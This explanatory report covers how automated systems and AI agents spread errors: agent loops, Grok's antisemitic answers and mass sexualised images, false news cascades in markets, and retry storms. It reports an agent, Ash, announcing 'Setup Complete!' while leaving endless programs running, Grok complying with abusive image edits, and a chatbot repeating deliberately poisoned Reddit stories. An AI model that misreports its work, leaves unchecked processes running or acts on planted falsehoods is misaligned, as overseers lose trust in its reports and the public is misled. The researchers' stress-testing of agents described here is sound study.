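- The program looks only for loops that are visible in the code. It leaves out agents that stay within their limits but go over the same ground without making progress.
- The projects were Python applications built with one of eight toolkits, each with at least one star (a user's bookmark) on GitHub. Some of them may never have had a user, while a single commercial agent may run millions of times a day.

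The true rate of looping among agents in use could therefore be much higher or lower than 0.7%. The study does show that missing limits occur with all eight toolkits, including in code from a company as experienced as NVIDIA. Hou and colleagues treat the missing limits partly as a security problem, because an attacker could write a request to keep an agent busy. The same code would also loop by accident if a model kept returning badly formatted answers.

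### Conversations between AI agents

The most detailed account of loops between live agents comes from a small study, *Agents of Chaos*. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, their own virtual computers and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

Two of the agents once started answering each other and did not seem to stop. Their owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. Shapira and colleagues, who call this an overreaction, later discovered that there had been no infinite loop, because a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. So R was below 1. If each prompt had led to three further messages on average, for example, R would have been 0.75, and the conversation would have died out once the user left. From outside, a conversation that people keep restarting looks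 much like one that sustains itself, as the reverts on Wikipedia did.

The incident made the researchers curious, so one of them tried to create a loop on purpose. These attempts are tests, not accidents, and they had mixed results:

- The researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
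- Ash then had to write the time of its last check into a file and watch the same file for changes, so that each check would create something new to find. Ash avoided the loop by writing two small programs to do the work, and reported "Setup Complete!" But both programs were endless loops, and Ash left them running.
- When Ash contacted Flux to compare notes, Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began replying to them. Ash correctly described what was going wrong but did nothing about it. After about six minutes Flux sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation.
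- Finally, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer every message from the other with some thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still doing so at least nine days later, and had designed a shared procedure for coordinating their work.

Flux's confusion resembles what happened to ARMM and probably to Tay, but Flux recovered without help. A language model can detect that it is repeating itself, while a fixed rule can do so only if a programmer has provided for it. This may be one reason the long exchange needed explicit instructions. Ash and Flux were told to reply to everything and to end with a question, which set R at 1 by design. On Moltbook, where no such instruction applied to everyone, comments rarely drew replies.

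The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 300 an hour, which is roughly two paragraphs of text. That is so little computing that an owner watching for a sudden surge in use would not have seen one. The two endless programs may be more worrying, because they came from an ordinary-sounding request and would have kept running after the conversation that produced them ended.

Noticing a loop also does little good if the agent can't stop it. In a separate test, researchers put Ash under pressure over a privacy mistake, and it announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding". It then replied to the next person who wrote to it, because it couldn't block incoming messages or stop its own program. Shapira and colleagues conclude that without a mute function, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed.

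## How do mentions, reposts and notifications carry a mistake to a mass audience?

A bot that answers each person only once, without getting stuck in a loop, can still spread a mistake widely if it answers in public and every answer has the same fault.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers in public on X, which has had the same parent company as xAI since March 2025. Users who doubt a post can write "is this accurate?" underneath it and tag @grok. What happens next is roughly this:

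1. X passes the mention to Grok's program.
2. The program collects the post and the thread around it and sends them to a language model, together with standing instructions from xAI known as the system prompt.
3. The model writes an answer, often under 450 characters long according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and the program posts it in the thread.
4. Readers repost or quote the answer, and X's ranking software can recommend it to people who follow neither Grok nor the person who asked.

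The last step determines how many people see any one answer, and most answers probably reach few. The second step is more dangerous because the same instructions accompany every request. If a bot answered 10,000 mentions an hour and 200 people read each answer, one bad line in its instructions could lead to two million readings of faulty answers an hour, even if nobody reposted anything.

In May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

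### The Grok incident of 8 July 2025

Two months later a similar fault arrived by another route. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the Grok account on X. The company said the fault was independent of the language model itself. In a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI explained that the update had unexpectedly brought back a set of obsolete instructions. It blamed three of them:

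- Grok was to speak bluntly, even if that offended "politically correct" people.
- It was to work out a post's tone, context and language and match them in its answer.
- It was to answer as a person would and "keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already said.

The second and third instructions would suit a shop's customer service bot, but on X they made Grok take its views from whatever thread it was in. xAI said the bot prioritised agreeing with earlier posts, even unsavoury ones, over answering responsibly or refusing.

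On 8 July, Grok responded to a troll account's cruel post about children who died in a flood in Texas. The account had a Jewish-sounding name, and Grok made antisemitic claims about people with such surnames. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

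xAI noticed bad answers that morning and began to investigate. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company switched the bot off, which puts the switch-off at about 3 p.m. Pacific time. If "morning" means Pacific time too, at least three hours passed between the first sign of trouble and the stop. The published statement doesn't say how many answers Grok posted in that time.

Grok's answers also became part of the threads it read, so the next time someone tagged it in the same thread, it would have received its earlier remarks as context. xAI said the instructions reinforced any leanings that users had already triggered there, including hate speech. Unlike Tay's loop, this one needed a person to start each round, but many people were willing to do so.

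xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing parts of the instructions and checking how the answers changed. They then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt on GitHub. The company also removed offensive posts, but screenshots of them continued to circulate.

xAI is the only source for this explanation, and it had a reason to prefer it. Over the preceding weekend the company had deliberately added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek, writing before xAI gave its full account, linked the failure to that line, which closely resembles the first of the three supposedly obsolete ones. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". These explanations can all be partly true. On any of them, a few sentences of text changed the bot's behaviour across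 a whole social network within hours, and the review that xAI had promised in May did not prevent it.

### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

The second Grok episode involved deliberate misuse rather than a comparable bug. Users asked the bot to turn photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, into sexualised images, and it complied because xAI had no effective limit to stop it. The images reached the public the same way as the answers in July.

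The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report on whether the companies broke Canada's private-sector privacy law, describes how Grok's image tools expanded on X. The @Grok account could generate images from March 2025 and edit existing ones about a month later. In July xAI gave it a model that preserved faces better. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's. The button led to Grok's separate website, where users could edit the picture and then post the result on X. The companies began investigating abuse on 28 December. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged.

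Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, an average of about 340 a minute and about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. These counts come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis of data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

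The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period starting on 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and 101 of those as probably showing children. Applied to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, these proportions give about 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them probably showing children.

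The 3 million figure has little sampling error, but the smaller figure rests on only 101 images. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in judging ages would widen that range. The Center also used a broad definition that included underwear and swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself would have counted. The 3 million is therefore not a count of images made without consent, although that abuse undoubtedly happened on a large scale.

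### How much did ease of use and public replies contribute?

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told the New York Times that earlier tools of this kind never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. These features can't explain the timing of the surge, because users had already been able to request edits in public replies for about eight months and the new button had been there for a week. The low count of 311,762 covers most of that week. Attention to the tool rose on 31 December, when the platform's owner showed his followers what it could do.

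Ease of use and public posting more plausibly explain why so much of that attention turned into images. Anyone who saw an altered picture in a thread could also see the request that produced it, and could make another by typing one line. Each reply thus advertised the feature to its readers. In private, only the person who asked would have seen the result, unless they shared it.

The Canadian commissioner found that the reported problems arose mainly with @Grok, whose replies are public by default, rather than with Grok's private versions. The public replies may explain this difference, but private images are also much harder for outsiders to find. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful images its separate app and website had produced, so nobody can properly compare the public and private versions.

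The limits that followed don't settle the question either. On 8 January X restricted image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers, and xAI says it blocked requests there for sexualised images of real people the same day. The number of images then fell sharply. The nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of the images it sampled from around the turn of the year, and in close to 10% on 13 and 14 January. But the payment requirement, the block and the public outcry coincided, so their effects can't be separated.

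The companies had not foreseen that public replies would affect the privacy risk. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general, but not those of the @Grok account, which it regarded as only "an alternative means of access" to image generation and automatic posting. The commissioner disagreed, because an image posted in a thread reaches everyone who can see the thread. xAI had also relied on limiting how many requests a person could make without logging in. It had not considered that many users might misuse the tool, which limits on each person cannot prevent.

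### What regulators have decided

So far they have decided little. In June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that both companies had broken the law and had taken too long, more than ten days, to introduce technical limits. It recommended suspending Grok's image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and kept the tool running, but committed to carrying out all the other recommendations. X said its measures had cut violations by about half, but the commissioner noted that X had not given a baseline for that figure. The commissioner has no power to compel compliance or impose penalties, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026).

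Ofcom, the British regulator, does have such powers, including fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but has not used them in this case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and was still open at the last update on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties concerning illegal content and had made no finding.

The European Commission is also investigating X under a law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. She argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system closely related to it. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

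A new EU ban took effect the day before. It covers AI systems made to produce such images and, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, systems put on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent those images. A company can therefore break the rule by leaving out these measures, whatever it intended the tool to do. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

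### Does reposting the same thing again reach more people?

A repost shows an existing post to the reposter's followers. On X, users can undo a repost and then repost again, which shows their followers the same post again, and a program can repeat this indefinitely.

In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) measured how often accounts repost the same post repeatedly and what effect this has. The title compares the practice to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a server with requests until it can't serve anyone else. They examined 4.43 billion reposts, made between April 2025 and March 2026, of posts that X classified as Japanese and that drew at least 1,000 reactions. They counted an account as a repeater if it reposted the same post three or more times.

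Accounts rarely reposted the same post more than once, but it happened to 895,086 posts, and one account reposted a single post more than 4,400 times. The 8,685 habitual repeaters, 2.4% of all repeaters, were responsible for 88% of the cases in which an account repeated a post. Most of the repeating was deliberate promotion. Groups of habitual repeaters converging on the same posts produced 83% of the repeats, and nearly all of those were reposts of text in Chinese characters that appeared to be commercial spam. The data don't show which accounts were bots.

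To see whether repeating brought in new people, the team paired posts that had early repeats with posts that had grown the same way up to that point without any. They then compared how many different accounts had reacted after seven days. When the main repeater's reposts usually drew few reactions, the repeated posts had reactions from little more than 40% as many accounts as their counterparts. When the repeater's reposts usually drew many, the difference was small, and which group had more depended on how long an early period the team checked for repeats.

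In a second comparison, the other post had a single repost from an account with similar reach. The difference was about 20% in favour of repeating when the team looked at repeats in the first hour, and close to zero for longer periods. The accounts' usual reach, not the number of repeats, predicted the final audience.

This doesn't prove that repeating a post is useless, because accounts with little reach may choose to repeat posts that are already failing, which would make repeating look less effective than it is. The researchers also found suitable comparison posts for at most 7.2% of the repeated posts, and they could count reactions but not views. Still, the result is plausible because an account that repeats a post mostly shows it to the same followers again.

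When Tay malfunctioned, its hundreds of millions of potential deliveries were all to the same 214,000 followers. The number of deliveries is the right measure of annoyance, but for a false statement that people might believe, the number of different people reached matters more. A single repost by an account with a large audience of its own can reach more new people than a thousand repeats to the same followers.

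### One mention, 400,000 inboxes

People have to check a social network to see its posts, but notifications are sent to them directly, and mentioning a group can notify every member. On GitHub, where programmers discuss software changes in threads, mentioning someone sends them a notification and, as GitHub announced in *Mention somebody, they're notified* (2011), subscribes them to the rest of the thread. GitHub extended this to teams in *Introducing Team Mentions*, so one mention subscribes every member.

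Mentioning a team on GitHub notifies its members, which works well for a team of ten. Epic Games, which makes the Unreal Engine software for building video games, had a GitHub team of about 400,000 because it gave outside developers access to its code by adding them to its organisation there. In 2022 a beginner proposed a small change that corrected some wording and the size of a logo, and mentioned @EpicGames/developers in the hope of speeding up its approval. Programmer DD reports in *How a Tiny PR Turned GitHub Into an Email Spam Engine* that the mention emailed the whole team.

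The subscriptions make such a mistake hard to stop because every later comment notifies the same 400,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them replies to complain, their 40 comments send 16 million more notifications. The thread will continue if each comment prompts just one of the 400,000 to add another. Locking the thread, as happened in this case, prevents new comments and ends the exchange immediately.

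A person made that mistake, but an AI agent that proposes code changes and tags reviewers could make it with the same single command. Epic's members also once received a flood of emails that no mention had triggered. According to a post on the company's forum, *Someone at EpicGames accidentally sent over 375000 emails*, a changed setting subscribed about 125,000 people to every new copy of the code. Three users made copies within three hours, and the poster calculated that this produced 375,000 emails.

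Gitcoin, a service that pays people to work on open-source software, had a program that posted comments on GitHub about available jobs. One Saturday a contributor ran a copy with the wrong settings, apparently by accident. The copy notified hundreds of projects between 8:29 and 8:40 in the morning, according to Gitcoin's *Github Notification Spam*. The comments contained an address that works only on the sender's own computer, a strong sign that the contributor had meant to run a private test.

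Gitcoin deleted as many of the comments as it could and clarified its setup instructions. It also moved the notification code into a separate program that people must install deliberately. This last change is the most useful, because a test copy without that code can't notify anyone, however badly its user configures it.

### Apple's summaries of news alerts

In December 2024 Apple brought AI features to iPhones in Britain, including one that condensed several notifications from the same app into a short summary on the lock screen. Within days, a summary of BBC News alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC complained to Apple.

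Other summaries contained similar errors. One, based on alerts from the New York Times, read "Netanyahu arrested", when in fact the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In early January, a summary of BBC alerts named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts championship hours before the final, which he did go on to win. Another misreported a story about a Brazilian tennis player as news that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

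Apple's software wrote these sentences, but they appeared under the news organisations' names and logos, with only a small symbol marking them as summaries. Readers who trusted the BBC had no obvious reason to doubt them. Apple first promised to make the labelling clearer. In mid-January 2025 it switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next update, and it released the update to the public later that month.

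An error in a push notification is hard to correct because people often read the alert once, dismiss it and never open the story. A newspaper can correct its website, but people who saw only the alert may never visit it. Apple's summaries were even harder to correct because each phone generated its own from whatever alerts had piled up on it. The BBC therefore had no copy of the text, no way to withdraw it and no list of the people who had seen it. It could have sent a correction to all its app's users, but most of them had probably never seen the mistake, and on many phones the same software might have summarised the correction too.

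## How does a false report pass from one automated system to the next?

A mistaken summary on a phone usually reaches only the phone's owner, but a mistaken news item can spread much further because news sites, search engines and financial data services constantly copy from each other, often automatically. These services tend to copy items without checking them, and to shorten them. Shortening may remove the date, the original source or any expression of doubt, which would help the next reader notice the mistake.

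Checking is also slower than copying. If four services in a row each take a minute to pass an item on, and a call to the company concerned takes 20 minutes, the fourth service will have published 16 minutes before anyone gets an answer.

### United Airlines, 8 September 2008

United Airlines' parent company filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and the Chicago Tribune reported it on 10 December. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, describe how that article became news again almost six years later:

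1. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article apparently entered the list of most viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. It carried no date that tied it to 2002.
2. A Google News program that scans websites for new stories found it and added it to Google's index.
3. On Monday morning, an employee of a financial information company searched for recent bankruptcies and came across it. The search terms were "united bankruptcy 2008", according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008).
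4. The employee sent a summary and a link to Bloomberg's service for financial professionals, which traders read on their terminals.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | The summary goes to Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | A steep fall begins | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | Bloomberg News runs a headline citing the article | |
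| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the shares | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg explains that the story dates from 2002 | halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Monday's close | | $10.92 |

The collapse took three minutes. The price had more than doubled from its low by the time Nasdaq stopped trading, presumably because some buyers had spotted the mistake or thought the shares were cheap. The halt gave everyone else 83 minutes to read the corrections, but it came too late for anyone who had sold at the bottom. A person who sold 1,000 shares at $3 received $8,250 less than they would have by selling when trading resumed.

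The companies disagreed about the missing date. Schaper (2008) reported for NPR that the research firm insisted Google had dated the story 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said the content clearly related to 2002, and both may be right. The article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, which should have puzzled anyone who knew that United was trading at about $12, but traders who saw only a summary or a headline had little chance of noticing the price.

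A person rather than a program brought the story to traders, and nobody seems to have established how much of the selling was automated. Lei and Li, cited by Carvalho and colleagues, found that traders used a type of order suited to buying or selling on several exchanges at once, and that trades became more frequent but no larger. This is evidence of hurried trading, which could have been done by people or programs.

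### How fully did the price recover?

United's shares ended the day 11.2% below Friday's close, although the correction had been public for hours. To find out how much of the gap was due to the false report, Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the price would have been without it, based on the shares' usual relationship with the US stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil.

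After three trading sessions, the shares were still more than two standard deviations below the estimate, too far to attribute to ordinary variation. They came within one standard deviation in the sixth session and matched the estimate on the seventh day. The model explained only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, so the exact day of recovery is uncertain. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt a week after the incident, but adding a measure of American banks' health to the model barely changed the result. The researchers tested several explanations for the delay, such as the shares having become harder to trade, and found no support for any of them.

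Shares of other airlines fell too, though the article was not about them. At their lowest, American, Continental, Delta and US Airways were down between 25.6% and 31.8%, and they closed down between 2.5% and 5.3%. Traders apparently took a bankruptcy at United as a bad sign for the whole industry. At the lowest prices, the five companies together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value, $1.2 billion of it at United.

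### An earthquake from 1925

In the United case a date went missing. In June 2017 a wrong date passed through two automated systems in plain sight.

The Los Angeles Times has a program called Quakebot that writes stories from the US Geological Survey's earthquake alerts. On 21 June, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the location of a 1925 earthquake near Santa Barbara that killed 13 people. The recorded position was about six miles off, according to The Washington Post (2017). The correction accidentally set off an email alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake, and Quakebot turned the alert into a story.

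CBS News' *False Alarm* (2017) reported that the alert gave the date as 29 June 2025. That date was a century after the real earthquake and eight years in the future, so one line of code comparing it with the clock could have blocked the story.

The newspaper told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews each Quakebot story before publication and that the stories rely on the Geological Survey alone. An editor with only one source can check that a story matches the alert, but not that the alert is right. Twitter was available as a second source that day. An earthquake of that size would have shaken millions of people, and The Washington Post describes readers wondering why nobody was tweeting about it. The newspaper soon published a correction. False alarms from the alert service are fairly common, according to CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*, but they rarely involve such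 large earthquakes in populated areas.

### The hacked Associated Press account, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, someone who had broken into the Associated Press's Twitter account posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the attack, as The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* reported.

After that, the false report spread as an honest mistake would have. Users retweeted it 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell 145 points, or about 1%, and recovered fully about four minutes later, according to The TRADE's *Don’t make a hash of it!*. Reuters estimated that the fall briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the companies in the S&P 500, a figure KQED also gives. The agency and the White House denied the report almost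 at once. It was easier to correct than most false reports because reporters work in the White House and could tell that nothing had exploded.

### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

Twelve years later, US shares moved much further on a false headline, this time with no known attacker. Share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs. Hassett replied that "the president is going to decide what the president is going to decide".

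Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) put together what happened next:

- **10:09:** Share prices began to climb.
- **10:11:** An X account called Hammer Capital, with about 1,000 followers at most, posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China. It attributed this to Hassett. No earlier public post is known.
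- **10:13:** An account called Walter Bloomberg posted the same words to about 850,000 followers. It has no connection with Bloomberg News.
- **10:14:** ForexLive, a market news site, warned that the source of the headline was unclear.
- **10:15:** Presenters on the business channel CNBC discussed the headline on air, and the channel then showed it in a banner.
- **10:19:** Reuters sent out an alert, citing CNBC.
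- **10:33:** CNBC reported that the White House called the story "fake news".
- **12:28:** Reuters withdrew its alert.

CNBC dropped the doubt about the headline within about a minute. One presenter said "I think we can go with this headline", adding "apparently", and another said they were still trying to find the source, but the banner included neither qualification.

Reuters based its alert on the Walter Bloomberg post but held it back until CNBC had aired a similar report, two Reuters journalists told The Desk (*Reuters publishes false report on Trump tariffs*, 2025). A second source is much weaker confirmation if it copied the first. Suppose an editor thinks a headline is equally likely to be true or false, and a typical source is nine times as likely to carry it if it is true. One source raises the probability that the headline is true to 90%. A second source raises it to about 99%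 if it is independent, but leaves it at 90% if it took the headline from the first.

The rising price also made the headline more believable. Czopek reports that the people behind Walter Bloomberg told the Wall Street Journal they had judged the headline credible "given the market movement". CNBC's presenters picked it up while looking for an explanation for the rally. The headline then gave people a reason to buy, which pushed the price up further.

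The total value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to market data quoted in NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The S&P 500 moved from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain during the morning and closed down 0.2%, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The headline didn't cause all of the rise, since prices had already begun to recover from their early lows. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China.

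Nobody has firmly established where the headline came from. Moreno, in *How a game of broken telephone added then subtracted $4 trillion*, cites a 404 Media report that it started with an alert from the news service Benzinga, based on misquotations on X. Hammer Capital said it had seen the news on CNBC and Reuters, but NBC News found that the Reuters headline it pointed to appeared nine minutes after its own post. Hammer Capital later said that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. This would fit the early rise in prices, but nobody has authenticated any such message.

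### How much did trading algorithms do?

Press coverage of both incidents emphasized programs that read headlines and trade on them. Some such programs very likely traded on both days. NBC News and Moreno mention them in connection with the tariff headline, and Wealth Professional, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the headlines set off high-frequency trading. None of these sources reports what share of the buying was automated.

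The evidence for 2013 is no better. An academic article, *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, points out that cause and effect are hard to trace because firms keep their algorithms secret and the crash was very fast. Brown, in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, found from his own trading charts that the selling started about two minutes after the post. A program set to sell on the words "explosions" and "White House" would have acted within a fraction of a second. The delay suggests that people sold first, or that programs waited until many accounts had repeated the news. But this is one trader's reading of a chart, and a few fast programs could have sold earlier without moving the price much.

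In the tariff case, people took most of the documented steps. Someone misread an interview, the owners of X accounts copied a line of text, and journalists decided to broadcast it. Traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering by 10:12. Algorithms probably made prices react faster, but the swing lasted long enough for people to have caused much of it.

Better checking of sources would not always help, because an official source can also be wrong. On 10 March 2026, during fighting around the Strait of Hormuz, the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, wrongly said that the US Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the strait. Department staff had put the wrong caption on a video, a spokesperson told AFP (2026), and there is no sign that AI was involved. The price of US crude oil fell by as much as 19%, and a fund linked to oil futures lost $84 million of its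 value in ten minutes, according to Fortune (2026). Oil had already been falling that day, as Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) notes, so the post caused only part of the drop.

### AI-written news and AI traders

AI errors in published news are common enough that the trade magazine Press Gazette keeps a running list of them, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026). The clearest case in which an error seems to have moved a share price involved Roadzen, a car insurance technology company, in 2025. The investment website The Motley Fool published an article about Roadzen's quarterly results by JesterAI, the site's program for writing news summaries. Roadzen had revenue of $10.9 million, and analysts had expected $11.4 million. The article gave the analysts' figure as more than $21 million, which made a shortfall of about 4% look like one of roughly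 half.

Nasdaq.com, AOL and other sites carried the article, and Roadzen's shares fell 10.2% that day, according to Quartz's *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data*. The real shortfall may have caused some of the fall. The Motley Fool corrected the article the next day and Nasdaq removed its copy, but AOL's copy was still online the following Monday.

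No comparable accident from 2026 seems to be well documented. Two cases from that year come close, but in both somebody planted the falsehood deliberately. According to OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, members of a Reddit group posted invented stories to mislead AI systems. DuckDuckGo's chatbot then stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and a news channel repeated the claim. Xinhua's *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026) reports that police in China penalised a man who, to earn income from page views, had used a language model to write a 3,000-character article with false claims about share-trading rules. It mentions no particular movement in prices.

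AI agents that trade without approval are not yet common at large investment firms. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders there think such agents are a long way off, partly because one might go wrong, though traders have an obvious interest in that view. *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some support to their caution. Researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash the management commentary from the quarterly reports of the 100 largest US companies and asked whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. When they reran the model on the same text, its recommendation changed in about 11% of cases. An agent that trades on such recommendations could therefore buy or sell by mistake even when every report it reads is true.

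## How do APIs and automatic retries turn a small fault into an outage?

When a program sends a request to an API and gets an error or no answer, it usually sends the request again. This automatic retry helps most of the time. On 10 June 2026, sporadic login errors affected about 9% of requests to GitHub's API for 80 minutes (GitHub, 2026). If such failures are independent, a program that tries up to three times fails only 0.07% of the time and sends about 10% more requests.

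When requests fail because a service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load. The Amazon Builders' Library guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because a program that retries takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* shows how quickly retries can build up. In its example, a server can answer 10,000 requests a second and rejects the rest. Other programs send it 10,100 new requests a second and retry each rejected one a second later.

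1. In the first second, the server rejects 100 requests.
2. In the next second, those 100 come back along with 10,100 new ones, so it rejects 200.
3. A second later it receives 10,300 and rejects 300.

After one minute at this rate, the server would be rejecting 6,000 of 16,000 requests per second, although demand is only 1% above its limit.

Slowing down can be worse for a server than rejecting requests. If a program times out after ten seconds and retries, its first request may still be in the server's queue, so the server may spend time on a response the program is no longer waiting for.

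### Retries at several layers

A click on a website typically passes through several programs. Code in the browser calls one server, which calls a second, which calls a database. Suppose the database stops working, and the browser and both servers each try each request up to four times. The first server then receives 4 requests, the second receives 16, and the database receives 64. In general, n attempts at each of d layers can turn one request into nᵈ. In an example from Amazon's guide, three attempts at each of five layers turn one request into 243.

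These are worst cases, in which every attempt fails. If each database request fails independently with probability p, four attempts at each of three layers produce an average of (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p) database requests per click. The average is 2 when half of the requests fail, about 10 when 90% fail, and 64 when all fail, so retries multiply the load most when the database is least able to handle it.

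An AI agent can add another layer of retries. Its language model may respond to an error by calling the same tool again, while the software that carries out the call and the services behind it also retry automatically. A fourth layer that makes up to four attempts raises the maximum total from 64 to 256. Hou and colleagues found agents with no limit on retries, and for those agents the total has no upper limit.

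Retries can also repeat an action that has already succeeded. If an agent orders a printer and the shop's confirmation arrives too late, the agent's software may order a second one. Amazon's guide recommends designing APIs so that repeating a request has no further effect. For example, each request can carry a unique token that lets the server recognise a repeat. This protection might fail if an AI agent writes a new request after an error, because the new request could carry a new token.

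### Overload that outlasts its cause

A service can stay overloaded after the original cause has ended, because its own response to the overload keeps the load high. Bronson and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), which draws on years of experience with large systems.

Google's example can fail in this way if rejecting a request uses some of the server's capacity. Suppose a rejection takes a fifth as much work as an answer, and 6,000 retries a second have built up when demand falls to 9,000 new requests a second, below the server's limit of 10,000. The server now receives 15,000 requests a second but can answer only 8,750, because rejecting the other 6,250 uses the rest of its capacity. Those 6,250 requests are retried a second later, up from 6,000, so the overload keeps growing.

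If only 4,000 retries had built up, the server would have rejected 3,750 requests, then fewer each second until it recovered. The tipping point is 5,000 retries, above which rejections grow each second. The reproduction number, R, is 1.25 while the server is overloaded, meaning each extra request leads to 1.25 more a second later. R falls to zero once the server has capacity to spare.

Fixing the original fault may therefore not be enough. Engineers may have to cut the load far below a level that the service handled easily the day before. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for a level that is always safe:

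safe load = normal capacity ÷ (largest increase in work × largest loss of capacity)

If programs retry each request at most twice, retries can at most triple the work, so a service that loses no capacity under stress is safe below a third of its limit. If they retry without limit, no load is guaranteed to be safe. Above the safe level, a service is vulnerable: it works normally until a large or long enough disturbance causes an outage. Operators usually accept this risk because keeping enough spare capacity to avoid it is expensive. In one study, a group of database servers was running at only 10% to 30% of capacity when a surge hit, and it recovered by itself once the surge ended.

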